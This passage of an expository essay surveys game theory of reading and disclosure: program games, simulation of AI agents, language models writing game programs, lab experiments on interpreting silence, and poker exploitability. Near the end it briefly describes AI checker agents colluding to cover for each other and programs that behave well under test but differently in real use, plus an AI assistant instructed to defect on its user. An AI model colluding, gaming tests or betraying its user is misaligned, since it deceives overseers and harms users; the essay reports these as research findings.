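Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass call players "translucent" if a change in their plans may leak out before they act. If the other player has a chance *d* of noticing a plan to defect, and defects in response, then defecting has an average payoff of 3 − 2*d*. This is less than the payoff of 2 from cooperating when *d* is greater than one half.

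Gauthier's definition doesn't determine what two constrained maximisers will do when they meet. If each cooperates only when she expects the other to, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both fit the definition. Anyone who writes such a disposition as a computer program has to settle which happens, because the program will either cooperate or defect.

### Programs that compare or run each other

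In a *program game*, each player submits a program, which receives the other program's source code and then chooses a move. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz defined a *program equilibrium* as a pair of programs in which neither player would gain by submitting a different one.

The simplest cooperative program is "cooperate if the other program's text is identical to mine, and otherwise defect". If both players submit it, both cooperate and each gets 2. A player who submits any other program faces defection and gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces this program to a 1984 paper by McAfee.

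A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that if one player adds a comment to the code, the original will defect against it, even though the comment doesn't change how the code plays. Two people who both want to cooperate therefore have to agree on the exact text first.

Caspar Oesterheld (2019) avoided this by having each program run the other instead of comparing texts. If both programs only simulated their opponent and copied its move, they would simulate each other forever. His program therefore cooperates immediately with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates and copies. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) explains that this halts because one of the nested simulations eventually cooperates without running another. Every program above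 it copies that move, so both players always cooperate. If ε is 5%, the chain has 20 programs on average.

A player who submits a program that always defects now gets 1 + 2ε on average, or 1.1 at ε = 5%, less than the 2 she would get by cooperating. Comments and variable names no longer matter, because only behaviour counts. The simulating program also cooperates with programs that search for proofs about their opponents, according to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022). But it doesn't extend easily to three players, because each program then has two others to simulate. At ε = 5%, each simulation starts 1.9 more on average, so the number of simulations grows without limit.

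### Programs that look for proofs

In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) study programs that try to prove what the opponent will do. DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation") searches every proof up to some length *k* and cooperates only if it finds one showing that the opponent will cooperate with it. CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection") defects only if it finds a proof that the opponent will defect.

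Suppose DUPOC plays against a copy of itself. To cooperate, it must prove that its copy cooperates, which seems to require proving that the copy proves that the original cooperates, and so on. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen, about 95% guessed that the proof search would run out and DUPOC would defect.

Both copies cooperate if *k* is large enough, because of a version of Löb's theorem from mathematical logic. If a proof system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", it can prove the statement itself. For "both copies cooperate", that conditional follows directly from the code, because a short enough proof of cooperation would make both programs cooperate. The theorem then guarantees that such a proof exists, and the programs find it.

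By the same reasoning, two copies of CUPOD defect against each other. A proof that they defect would make them defect, and it follows that such a proof exists. CUPOD therefore does worse against a copy of itself than the other program does, even though it looks more generous.

If the programs couldn't read each other, neither would find a proof. Two CUPODs would then cooperate and get 2 each, and two DUPOCs would defect and get 1 each. Letting them read each other reverses both results, so each CUPOD gets 1 less and each DUPOC gets 1 more. Critch and colleagues suggest that an institution about to reveal its inner workings should first consider becoming more like DUPOC. Two companies may be cooperating only because neither understands the other well enough to predict betrayal, and revealing how they work could end that cooperation. This is an analogy, since companies don't search for proofs,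 but it gives a reason to change a rule before publishing it.

DUPOC also defects against opponents that would cooperate but whose code is too complicated for a proof of length *k* to show it.

Critch and colleagues conjectured, but couldn't prove, that DUPOC defects against CUPOD while CUPOD cooperates. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves it for a specific proof system. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns each program into the other and any proof into an equally long proof of the swapped statement, so the two programs must make opposite moves. DUPOC never cooperates with an opponent that defects, so DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates.

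### Paying to run the other side

Often only one side can read the other, and doing so takes resources. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) gives the example of Alice, who has $100,000 in savings and is considering an AI assistant from a company called Bobble. If the AI cooperates, it earns $50,000, which Alice and Bobble split. If Bobble has told it to defect, it takes the whole $150,000. Alice expects this and turns the assistant down, so neither gains anything.

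Now suppose Bobble shares enough code that Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to run the AI in a sandbox and find out what it will do. In the new equilibrium, Alice runs this test five times out of six and otherwise trusts Bobble blindly. Bobble tells the AI to defect 7% of the time, because at that rate the $7,000 Alice saves by skipping the test equals her expected loss from blind trust. Alice gains $16,250 on average and Bobble gains $25,000. The old equilibrium, in which Alice walks away, still exists.

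If the test cost only $1,000, Bobble would defect 1% of the time, but Alice would still run the test five times out of six. She has to test just often enough to remove Bobble's temptation to defect, and that frequency doesn't depend on her costs.

Kovařík and colleagues proved that simulation can make both players better off when the only obstacle is a lack of trust in the player being simulated, provided the simulation doesn't take too many resources. In a zero-sum game, being simulated can never help a player. For example, a thief who can simulate the person hiding a letter in one of two drawers will know which drawer to open.

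Being able to read someone can also hurt the reader. In this game, the reader chooses the row and his payoff comes first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

If he can't read her, she plays left because it is better for her whatever he does, and he plays down and gets 2. If she is sure he will read her move first, she plays right, and his best reply is up, which gives him 1.

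In another of their examples, simulation hurts both sides. You and a partner can start a business that earns each of you 100. Your partner would then put the profits in an account protected by a four-letter password. Without simulation, you would never try to guess the password, because there are 456,976 possibilities and a wrong guess means jail. If you could easily simulate your partner choosing the password, you could learn it and take the money. Your partner foresees this and refuses to start the business, so neither of you earns the 100.

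These results assume that a simulation reveals the exact action, including the outcome of any random choice. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) considers a simulator who can't see the random draw in advance. This makes the business viable again, because simulating your partner shows only that every password is equally likely.

If the test reveals only the AI's odds of defecting, Bobble can set them at 20%. Alice then expects 0.8 × $25,000 − 0.2 × $100,000 from trusting the AI, which is zero, so she is only just willing to trust it. The test can't gain her anything, so she won't pay for it. But if she doesn't test, Bobble prefers to have the AI defect every time, so Alice walks away again.

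Cooperation can return if Alice can trust Bobble a little. Suppose she can offer a trial project that risks $10,000 and earns them $10,000 each. If Alice tests Bobble's program, she will offer the full $100,000 account only if the chance of defection is at most one in seven. Otherwise, she will prefer the trial. At one in seven, she expects to earn about $7,100, so a test is worth paying for. If the test costs $1,000, there is an equilibrium in which she tests two times out of seven and otherwise offers the trial. Bobble uses the one-in-seven program 90% of the time and a program that always defects 10% of the time. Alice averages about $5,400 and Bobble about $21,400.

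### Reading the rule and reading the secret

These models differ in what they let the reader learn.

| Model | What the reader learns | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Program games | the other player's whole program | random draws made during play |
| Kovařík and colleagues' simulation | the exact move | nothing that affects the move |
| Simulation with unpredictable randomisation | the odds of each move | the result of the draw |
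| Conditional disclosure | the program | private facts, until the program releases them |

If the holder who has a private evening one night in 100 is a program, an asker may be able to read its code but not its memory of last night. That asker is in the position that the database proofs assume, and a rule of always refusing still works.

An asker who can copy the program along with its memory gains an advantage, even if he can only ask it questions. Suppose the program refuses to answer after a private evening or when a hundred-sided die shows a 1. After one refusal, the chance of a secret is about 50%. If a fresh copy rolls the die again and also refuses the same question, the chance rises to 99%. The program can prevent this by keeping the first roll and reusing it, as with repeated survey questions. Always refusing also works, since every copy gives the same answer. No rule about what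 to say will help if the asker can read the memory directly.

If agents can read each other's rules but not each other's private information, an agent with a secret can choose to reveal it only to those whose rules prevent them from misusing it. Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton developed this idea in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2023).

Suppose a plaintiff has secret evidence that would win her $80,000 in court. A trial costs each side $10,000, so she would keep $70,000 and the defendant would lose $90,000. Both would prefer to settle for $80,000, but the defendant won't offer that much without seeing the evidence. If she shows it to him, he can prepare a rebuttal that cuts her expected award to $40,000, and then offer her only $30,000. So she keeps it secret and they go to trial.

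Suppose each side acts through a program that the other can read. The plaintiff's program reads the defendant's and releases the evidence only if that program would pay $80,000 and never use the evidence to prepare a rebuttal. Submitting such a program saves the defendant $10,000, and the plaintiff also gains $10,000. DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that, under certain conditions, programs of this kind can support equilibrium outcomes with no such waste, without a mediator.

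Conditional disclosure helps when sharing the proof is itself dangerous. The car seller who shows a certificate doesn't need this protection, because a buyer can't use the certificate against her. Conditional disclosure requires being able to read the asker's code, which isn't possible with an ordinary asker.

People who can't read each other's code can use a simpler condition. *Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device* (2026) studies agreements that keep signers' names private until enough people have joined, so nobody can identify the signers of a failed campaign. Such an agreement makes a coalition larger only if a credible first group has already committed and the threshold is achievable.

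### Language models as players

Until recently, people wrote all the programs in these games by hand. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models could read and write these programs.

The researchers first gave models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models had to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the names of the strategies, and 84% when they scrambled every name in the code. Strategies that used randomness were harder to predict. Mistral Small improved from 40% to 80% when it reasoned step by step before answering.

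The researchers then had copies of Kimi K2, an open-weight model, write programs to play against each other. In each of ten rounds, a model could read its opponent's previous program before writing its own. The researchers told some copies to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. The deceptive copies didn't score much better than their opponents.

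Programs that analysed the opponent's code during play were most common in the first round. After that, the models mostly adapted between rounds, and in the prisoner's dilemma they settled on simple programs that responded to the opponent's past moves.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner simulated populations in which successful types spread, and the results depended on the game. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a population could end up all honest or all deceptive. In a coin-collecting game on a grid, the plain score-maximisers took over from every starting point. The simulations covered only two games and used one model to write the programs, so they are weak evidence about which type would win elsewhere.

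The models they tested are now old. Duclaux and colleagues used agents built on newer models, from Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable families, to write most of a formal proof library for program games. The library has about 159,000 lines, and a proof checker verified every theorem.

### When reading isn't enough

Critch and colleagues describe a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent will defect". As an easy exercise, they asked what it does against an opponent that always cooperates, and answered that both cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues proved that the program instead defects, exploiting its harmless opponent. In logic, an "if" statement counts as true when its first half is false, so the program makes its own condition true by defecting, and Löb's theorem shows that it can prove that condition.

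For some pairs of programs, nobody knows the outcome. One program in Duclaux and colleagues' collection cooperates unless its opponent's text exactly matches CUPOD's. Whether DUPOC cooperates with this program depends on an unsolved problem about the length of proofs.

Real readers usually see only part of an agent. Duclaux and colleagues simulated this by giving each of eight programs a signal about its opponent, in the form of a probability for each program it might be facing. A program cooperated if it was likely enough to be facing one that it would cooperate with. When the required probability was 50%, full cooperation became possible once the signal removed 14% of the uncertainty about the opponent, for signals based on how programs behave, or 7%, for signals based on how similar their code is. When the required probability was 80%, a signal based on behaviour had to remove 48%. Programs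 that required certainty needed a signal that removed all the uncertainty. Every simulated population came to cooperate fully above these thresholds, and none did below them.

Cooperation between the players can be bad for everyone else. Duclaux and colleagues consider AI agents that are supposed to check each other's work but could cooperate by covering for each other. Whoever runs such a system may want to stop the agents from reading each other's code.

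All of these models also assume that the code a reader sees is the code that will run. Kovařík and colleagues note that the other side might hand over fake code, or change the code afterwards. Duclaux and colleagues proved that if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other sees, the only stable outcomes in which players don't randomise are those of the ordinary game, where neither can read the other's code. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means both players defect.

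Testing a program without seeing its code leaves the same loophole. A player can submit a program that behaves well on the inputs the tester tries and differently on all others. Tests deter this only if the program can't distinguish them from real use. Kovařík and colleagues expect this to become harder to ensure as AI agents grow more capable.

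## Laboratory experiments: do people see through silence?

Unlike an agent that can run its opponent's program, people have to work out what a refusal means, and the reading probability *q* depends on how many succeed. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had students play, for money, a game much like the one between the car seller and the buyer.

### A game of secret numbers

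In each round, a computer paired up the players and drew a whole number from 1 to 5 for each pair, with all five equally likely. One player, the sender, saw the number and chose whether to report it. Senders couldn't lie, because a report always showed the true number. If the sender didn't report it, the other player, the receiver, saw a blank space. The receiver then guessed the number, to the nearest half. Everyone knew these rules, so a receiver who saw a blank knew that the sender had chosen not to report the number.

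A receiver earned 110 points for a perfect guess and fewer points the further off the guess was. A sender earned 110 points if the receiver guessed 5 and fewer points for lower guesses, whatever the true number was. Two hundred points were worth about a dollar. If everyone reasons as the unraveling argument assumes, senders report every number except perhaps a 1, and receivers guess 1 whenever they see a blank.

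The main sessions had 324 participants, mostly undergraduates, who each played 45 rounds and earned $26.60 on average. Some kept the same role throughout, while others switched roles at random. Some of those who switched also got feedback after every round, which told them the true number, the guess and their own earnings. The 2018 revision of Jin and colleagues' working paper gives these averages:

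| | No feedback, fixed roles | No feedback, switching roles | Feedback, switching roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 114 | 120 | 90 |
| Senders who reported a 1 | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| Senders who reported a 2 | 42% | 43% | 50% |
| Senders who reported a 3 | 82% | 78% | 85% |
| Senders who reported a 4 | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| Senders who reported a 5 | 97% | 93% | 95% |
| True average after silence | 1.73 | 1.80 | 1.68 |
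| Receivers' average guess after silence | 2.24 | 2.28 | 1.90 |
| Senders' estimate of that guess | 2.27 | 2.14 | 1.62 |

Receivers realised that silence was bad news. If they had drawn no inference from it, they would have guessed 3, the average of all five numbers. But without feedback they guessed about half a point too high, 40% of the way from the right answer to 3.

An average like this could come from everyone being slightly naive, or from a mixture of naive and shrewd receivers. Jin and colleagues estimated each receiver's naivety separately and found that most were close to one extreme or the other. For the group with fixed roles, their model gives an overall degree of naivety between 4% and 59%, after allowing for confusion and generosity towards the sender. If we treat that as the share of naive receivers, at least four in ten saw through the silence. That is twice the threshold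 of 0.2 in the first worked example, so a holder with as much to lose as the one there shouldn't rely on askers like these being naive.

Senders with low numbers could still gain from silence. In the fixed-role sessions, receivers guessed 2.24 on average after silence and 1.25 after a reported 1, so a sender with a 1 could raise the guess by about one point by staying silent. Silence made hardly any difference for a sender with a 2, because the average guess after a reported 2 was 2.20. A sender with a 3 lost about three quarters of a point by staying silent.

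The narrow result for a 2 explains why silence persisted. Receivers guessed above 2, so the unraveling stopped there. If they had guessed the true average of 1.73, senders with a 2 would have done better to report it, and the unraveling could have continued.

After the 45 rounds, the researchers asked senders to estimate receivers' average guess after silence. These estimates were close to the truth, especially in the sessions without feedback. In more than 85% of their decisions, senders reported a number above their own estimate or withheld one below it.

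Receivers understood senders less well. In the fixed-role sessions, they thought senders had reported only 27% of 2s, when senders had actually reported 42%, so they overestimated how likely a blank was to hide a 2. This happened even when people played both roles, so the same person could shrewdly withhold low numbers in one round and be too trusting in the next. Jin and colleagues suggest that the receiver's job is harder because it takes hypothetical thinking. A receiver has to work out what the sender would have done with each of the other numbers, while a sender only has to predict a guess.

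Raising the stakes made no clear difference. At the end of the fixed-role sessions, 57 receivers made one more guess at ten times the usual rate. They fell short of the best available payoff by 9.3% on average, compared with 10.5% before, a difference that could easily be chance. But a perfect guess still earned only $4.40, and an employer deciding whom to trust with the accounts has more reason to think hard about a refusal than these receivers did.

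Receivers also guessed too high after silence when the game used more numbers and when it was run at a second university. When 84 people played with numbers from 1 to 10, receivers guessed 3.42 on average after silence, while the true average was 2.62. Among 212 participants at New York University, receivers guessed 0.45 too high, close to the 0.48 in the matching Harvard sessions.

### What feedback teaches

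Receivers who saw the true number after every round eventually stopped making the mistake. In the first 15 rounds they guessed 0.30 too high after silence, and in the last 15 only 0.03 too high. Senders also adjusted, and by the last five rounds they reported every 3 and two thirds of their 2s.

Receivers seem to have learned from seeing particular mistakes. When receivers with feedback had guessed too high, they lowered their guess at the next silence by about 0.4 more than receivers in the fixed-role sessions, who never saw the number.

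Receivers who played both roles without feedback improved only a little. Their guesses were too high by 0.58 in the first 15 rounds and by 0.42 in the last 15. With fixed roles, the error went from 0.51 to 0.59, so receivers did not get better at interpreting silence over 45 rounds.

After round 45, the researchers came close to publishing the senders' rule by showing the players who had switched roles how many times senders in their session had reported and withheld each number. Everyone then played five more rounds. Those who had never had feedback guessed 2.17 on average after silence, up from 2.13 in the previous five rounds, although the withheld numbers still averaged about 1.6. In the 2015 version of the paper, Jin and colleagues reported that this kind of information improved guesses, but their later analysis found no significant effect.

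So an asker may have the rule and still not act on it. To use these figures, a receiver had to turn the counts of withheld numbers into an average, which is harder than seeing that they had guessed 3 when the number was 1. A plain sentence such as "most senders hide 1s and 2s" might have worked better, but the experiment didn't try one. A holder who publishes a rule therefore raises *q* only as far as people can work out what the rule implies.

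Even the receivers who learned to guess correctly didn't learn much about how senders behave. After 45 rounds with feedback, they thought senders had reported 32% of 2s, but the real figure was 50%. According to Jin and colleagues, Li and Schipper (2018) found that players also had trouble applying what they had learned to a game with a different range of numbers. A friend who has learned what it means when the holder won't discuss an evening may still have to learn what it means when the holder won't discuss money.

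Outside the laboratory, how quickly people learn depends on how soon they find out the truth. In an example from Jin and colleagues, a shopper soon finds out whether a T-shirt holds its colour, but a diner may never find out how clean the restaurant's kitchen was.

In most of the other experiments that Jin and colleagues review, holders keep middling news to themselves, but the results differ on how well askers interpret this. Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters (2011) found that senders with middling information sometimes sent vague messages, and that receivers drew the wrong conclusions from them. Forsythe, Isaac and Palfrey (1989) observed unraveling in a market where buyers bid against each other for items whose quality the seller could reveal or hide. Jin and colleagues point out that auctions introduce their own biases, which makes it hard to tell how well those buyers understood silence.

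Many holders avoid lying even when they can lie. Some senders in an experiment by Sánchez-Pagés and Vorsatz (2009) chose silence even though they had to pay for it. *Deceptive Communication* reports a game in which senders with a reason to deceive preferred evasion to a direct lie, especially when they could tell part of the truth. This supports Davis's worry that people who dislike lying will instead mislead by choosing what to reveal.

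### Refusing a personal question

The receivers in the number game saw a blank space from an anonymous partner. But someone who asks a colleague a question and hears "I'd rather not say" may resent the refusal, regardless of what the colleague is withholding.

John, Barasz and Norton (2016), in *Hiding personal information reveals the worst*, ran seven experiments on how people judge those who withhold information. In one, participants chose which of two people they would rather date. The first declined to say whether they had ever hidden a sexually transmitted disease from a partner, while the second admitted to bad behaviour. Vedantam (2016) reported that 64% preferred the one who admitted it.

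People don't seem to expect this reaction. In another experiment, participants imagined applying for a job and being asked about drug use. Discover reports that 70% of them preferred not to answer, but a different group who played the employer preferred to hire someone who admitted using drugs.

In the most informative experiment, two job candidates were asked for the worst exam grade they had ever received. One wrote "F" and the other opted out. Leslie John told the Harvard Gazette (2016) that people preferred to hire the candidate who admitted the F and found that candidate more trustworthy. Yet they also guessed that the other candidate's worst grade was significantly higher.

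This helps explain why askers seem too forgiving in the number game and too harsh in conversation. By the unraveling argument, participants should have assumed that the silent candidate also had an F. They guessed a better grade, just as receivers in the number game guessed too high after a blank, but they also thought less of the candidate for hiding the grade.

The number game left almost no room for that second judgement, because receivers earned money only for accurate guesses and didn't have to decide whether to trust or hire anyone. Some of them may have wanted to punish silence anyway, though the evidence is slight. When 26 players guessed again in a version where their guess no longer affected a real sender, their guesses rose by 0.2 on average. They may have been marking silent senders down before, but with so few players the rise could be chance.

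Harvard Magazine's *The Company We Keep* contrasts how much hiding information hurts individuals with how much it hurts businesses. A likely reason for the difference is that a restaurant that doesn't post its hygiene grade hasn't refused to answer anyone in particular.

These social penalties weaken the case for always refusing. In the earlier example where an innocent refusal lost the holder 1 in goodwill, refusing every day was worthwhile once *q* passed about 0.1. If a refusal actually loses 3, *q* has to pass about 0.3. The job-application experiment suggests that holders often underestimate this loss, so they may refuse when they would do better to answer.

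### Deflecting and dodging

A holder can avoid some of this harm by not appearing to refuse. In *The economic and interpersonal consequences of deflecting direct questions*, Bitterly and Schweitzer (2020) used eight experiments to study deflection, which they define as answering a question with another question. They compared it with answering honestly, lying and openly declining to answer.

In a typical case, an interviewer asks a candidate, "Do you have any other offers?" HKUST (2022) notes in its summary of the research that many candidates would have to say no, which weakens their position in salary negotiations. Wharton Executive Education's *The Art of Deflection* (2020) suggests answering some questions like this with a joke. If someone asks how much you earn, you might reply, "Will that impact who pays for coffee?"

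According to Wharton Executive Education, people who deflect a question by asking one of their own are trusted and liked more than those who decline to answer or deceive, because people generally like those who seem curious and open. Bitterly and Schweitzer add in a 2017 poster that deflection breaks the norm of answering questions but also exploits it, since the other person feels obliged to answer the new question and doesn't press the old one.

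The poster plots how much people liked each kind of response against how much money it left the respondent. The best-liked response, which appears to be the honest answer, scored 5.2 for likability but left only $900. Another, which appears to be deflection, scored 4.9 and left $3,700. If so, respondents who deflected kept most of the money and were liked almost as much as those who answered honestly.

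Like selective refusal, deflection is exploitable if candidates use it only when they have no other offer. Candidates who always deflect avoid this, but then they can't use a real offer to ask for more money.

Politicians often answer a different question instead of staying silent. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary during much of the Vietnam War, advised people to answer the question they wished they had been asked. Rogers and Norton (2011), in *The Artful Dodger*, tested how well this works in four studies based on a mock political debate.

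In the first study, 333 people watched a four-minute clip online in which a moderator asked a politician about either health care or illegal drugs. The politician gave the same answer about health care in both versions. Viewers then picked the moderator's question from a list of four. When the question was about health care, 85% picked correctly, compared with 45% when it was about drugs. Most of those who missed the drug question thought the moderator had asked about health care.

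Whether viewers noticed the dodge depended on what they were looking for. Among those who saw the dodge without special instructions, 39% remembered the real question. That fell to 25%, no better than guessing, among viewers told to think about whether they liked the speakers, and rose to 69% among those told to watch for whether the speakers answered the questions. In another study, with 288 people, displaying the question on the screen during the answer raised the share who remembered the question from 39% to 88%.

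This is close to a direct measurement of an exploitable policy. The speaker used the same words each time, but the dodge worked much less well once viewers knew to check for it. A dodge also differs from a refusal, because viewers who don't notice it have no refusal from which to draw a meta-inference.

In a study of 243 listeners by Rogers and Norton, dodging a question did the speaker little harm as long as his answer was on a related subject. The study averaged ratings of trust, liking, honesty and ability on a six-point scale. The speaker scored 3.46 when he answered the question he was asked and 3.28 when he responded to a question about drugs by talking about health care, a difference that could be due to chance. He scored 2.75 when he gave the same answer to a question about the War on Terror, and the listeners who remembered that question tended to rate him lowest.

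In another study, with 275 viewers, the speaker scored higher when he dodged the question fluently (3.24) than when he answered it with pauses and "um"s (2.78). The difference was modest, a little under 0.4 standard deviations. This result fits Yudkowsky's worry about quick talkers.

All of these people were watching someone else's conversation. Rogers and Norton say that an employer questioning an employee might be more motivated to notice a dodge, although taking part in a conversation also leaves less attention for checking the answer. The asker can also repeat the question, and then the holder has to answer, lie or openly refuse.

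### Silence meant kindly

Sometimes the holder stays silent to spare the asker's feelings. *The surprising costs of silence* (2018) compares saying nothing with telling a kind lie, in seven experiments with 3,883 people. People in the speaker's position often thought that leaving something out was more ethical than lying, while listeners often thought the opposite. Speakers gave more weight to the downsides of deception for themselves, such as guilt, while listeners cared more about whether it would help or harm them.

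Chicago Booth's *Why We Should Teach People How to Lie* gives the example of a man in a badly fitting suit who may notice that nobody has commented on it and feel anxious all day. He draws a meta-inference from the silence because he knows his friends would normally have said something nice. A compliment would have hidden their opinion better, for the same reason that saying "I stayed at home" hides a fugitive better than refusing to answer.

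Silence may even suggest something worse than the truth. Emma Levine, a researcher who has studied these reactions, told Hidden Brain's *When It's Okay to Lie* that when people are met with silence in a frightening situation, such as a patient with a kidney problem, their minds go "everywhere and anywhere", not just to the most likely explanation. Receivers in the number game were instead too optimistic, but they had no reason to fear the number and knew it couldn't be lower than 1.

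People judge silence differently when it isn't aimed at them. Medical Xpress' *Children, as well as adults, are more lenient towards 'lies of omission'* (2021) reports a Kobe University study by Hayashi and colleagues in which adults and children who read about other people's behaviour judged lies of omission more leniently than spoken lies. A holder who asks a neutral friend whether silence would be acceptable may therefore get a more favourable answer than the person who wants the information would give.

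People who prefer a kind lie to silence may still prefer the truth to both. Katarzyna Cantarero and Michał Białek asked nearly 900 Americans to judge people who gave feedback to two cooks whose dishes had failed. Science in Poland reports that participants rated those who lied to spare a cook's feelings as more moral than those who told the blunt truth. But according to Nautilus, 70% chose the honest person when they had to pick someone to give feedback on their own work.

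### Refusals under a standing policy

In the conversation experiments, people reacted to a single response from someone they had just met or read about. They didn't know whether that person always refused such questions, so they couldn't treat the refusal as routine. The experiments therefore show how much a refusal hurts the person refusing when the asker doesn't know their rule, and may overstate the harm to someone who has explained it.

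John and colleagues found that people thought worse of someone for withholding information when that person had chosen to withhold it, which suggests that an explanation could help. A doctor who cites a duty of confidentiality isn't personally choosing to shut the asker out, so the asker has less reason to take offence. A holder who made up their own rule can't use that excuse as easily, because the asker may object to the rule itself.

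The holder could also do worse over time. *Secret disclosure and social relationships in groups* reviews earlier research that linked withholding personal information to less trust, closeness and satisfaction with the relationship. Spouses and close friends also get the kind of feedback that taught receivers to read silence correctly, so with them the holder faces a higher *q* and loses more from each refusal.

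## Poker programs: the trade-off measured

In two-player poker, researchers can calculate the worst that an opponent could do to a player. They can't calculate the worst that an asker could do to a holder, though they can estimate how many people see through a refusal. Each poker player holds private cards, and every bet reveals something about them. Programs can play millions of hands to measure what a strategy wins from a particular opponent, and a computer can also calculate how the strategy would do against an opponent who knew it exactly. John von Neumann, the founder of modern game theory, thought games with hidden information were closer to life than games without it. *Heads-Up Limit Hold’em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) retells a conversation in which he said that real life "consists of bluffing, of little tactics of deception".

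### A game with one bet

Suppose there is 1 in the pot. One player, the bettor, is equally likely to have an unbeatable hand or a worthless one, and only she knows which. She can bet 1 or decline. If she declines, the players show their hands and the better hand takes the pot. If she bets, the other player, the caller, can fold and give up the pot, or match her bet and see her hand.

If she never bluffs, a bet always means a strong hand, and if he knows this, he folds every time. She then wins the pot of 1 on half of all hands, an average of 0.5. If she bets every hand, her bets reveal nothing, but he can call every time. She then wins 2 with a strong hand and loses 1 with a weak one, which also averages 0.5, so hiding her hand completely guarantees her no more than revealing it.

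In equilibrium, she bets every strong hand and bluffs with half of the weak ones, which makes one bet in three a bluff. The caller risks 1 to win 2, so at that rate he does equally well by calling or folding. If he calls a share *c* of her bets, she earns

½(1 + *c*) + ¼(1 − 2*c*) = 0.75

on average. The first term comes from strong hands and the second from bluffs, and *c* cancels out. She can tell him this rule without losing anything, as long as he can't see which weak hands she picks for bluffing.

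Now suppose that he calls 80% of the time because he hates being bluffed.

| Weak hands she bluffs with | Chance that a bet means a strong hand | Her winnings if he calls 80% of bets | Her winnings if he knows her rule | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| a quarter | 80% | 0.825 | 0.625 | 0.125 |
| half | 67% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| all | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

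Never bluffing earns the most from this caller, 0.90, but only 0.50 if he learns the rule and starts folding. The equilibrium strategy earns 0.75. By the threshold formula, it is better when the probability *q* that he learns the rule exceeds (0.90 − 0.75)/(0.90 − 0.50), or 0.375.

He may learn the rule quickly, because he sees her hand whenever he calls. If she were bluffing at the equilibrium rate, he would have only about a 4% chance of calling eight bets without catching a bluff. She bets on half of all hands and he calls 80% of those bets, so eight calls take about 20 hands. By then she has earned 3 more than the equilibrium strategy would have. If he starts folding every time and she doesn't notice, she loses that gain over the next 12 hands.

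He may also have been calling too often on purpose, to get her to stop bluffing. Calling 80% of her bets costs him nothing while she plays the equilibrium strategy, and he can start folding once she stops bluffing.

### What a reader could win

Most of the research uses heads-up limit Texas hold'em. Two players each receive two private cards, share five public ones, and bet in four rounds with fixed bet sizes. Researchers measure results in millibets per hand, where a millibet is one thousandth of the smaller bet. A player who folds every hand loses an average of 750 millibets per hand.

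To find a strategy's exploitability, a computer looks up how often the strategy takes each action in each situation, then works out which opposing strategy would win the most against it. An opponent playing that way knows the strategy but not the hidden cards or the result of any random draw. This calculation was too slow for the full game until *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, 2011) introduced a faster method.

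No-limit hold'em, in which players choose how much to bet, is still too large for an exact figure. *DeepStack* (2017), which introduced a program of the same name, reports a test that finds a lower bound on how much a program can lose. The tester knows how often the program takes each action, uses this to estimate what cards it holds, and chooses from a short list of replies. Older programs from the Annual Computer Poker Competition lost four times as much to this tester as they would have lost by folding every hand. The tester lost heavily to DeepStack. That doesn't prove DeepStack is safe, because a tester that looked further ahead might find a weakness.

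Exploitability measures what happens when *q* is 1, but most opponents can't read a program's strategy. Davis (2015) points out that the measure ignores how likely the worst case is and can be a poor guide to results against actual opponents. The competition had an event that rewarded total winnings. Johanson and Bowling (2009) report in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* that in two successive years the winner of this event lost to some of the other programs but came first by taking the most money from the weakest ones.

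### Exploiting a habit without relying on it

To exploit an opponent, a program needs a model of how that opponent plays. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, built models of seven poker programs, typically from 5 million observed hands each, and computed a best response to each model. The best response to a weak program called A60 won 2,170 millibets per hand from it, but lost to all seven other programs it played, including by 701 to A80, another weak program. CFR5, a program close to equilibrium, won only 93 from A60 but didn't lose to any program.

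Their compromise was the *restricted Nash response*. They imagined a player who has studied an old version of a program and is about to face a new one. She might expect it to play 75% of hands as before but not know how it will play the rest. So she prepares for an opponent who follows her model of the old version with probability *p* and otherwise does whatever hurts her most. A computer can find her best strategy by solving a modified game in which a hidden random draw decides, on each hand, whether the opponent must follow the model.

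In the one-bet game, suppose the model is the man who calls 80% of bets. If *p* is above 0.625, he calls more than half of her bets overall even if he folds whenever he is free to choose. Bluffing then loses money, so she never bluffs. If *p* is lower, he can fold often enough when free to bring his overall calling rate down to half, and her restricted Nash response is the equilibrium strategy. The switch comes when he has a 37.5% chance of being free to choose, the same threshold as before. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) describes the free opponent as a rational player who knows our beliefs about him, so 1 − *p* is very close to *q*.

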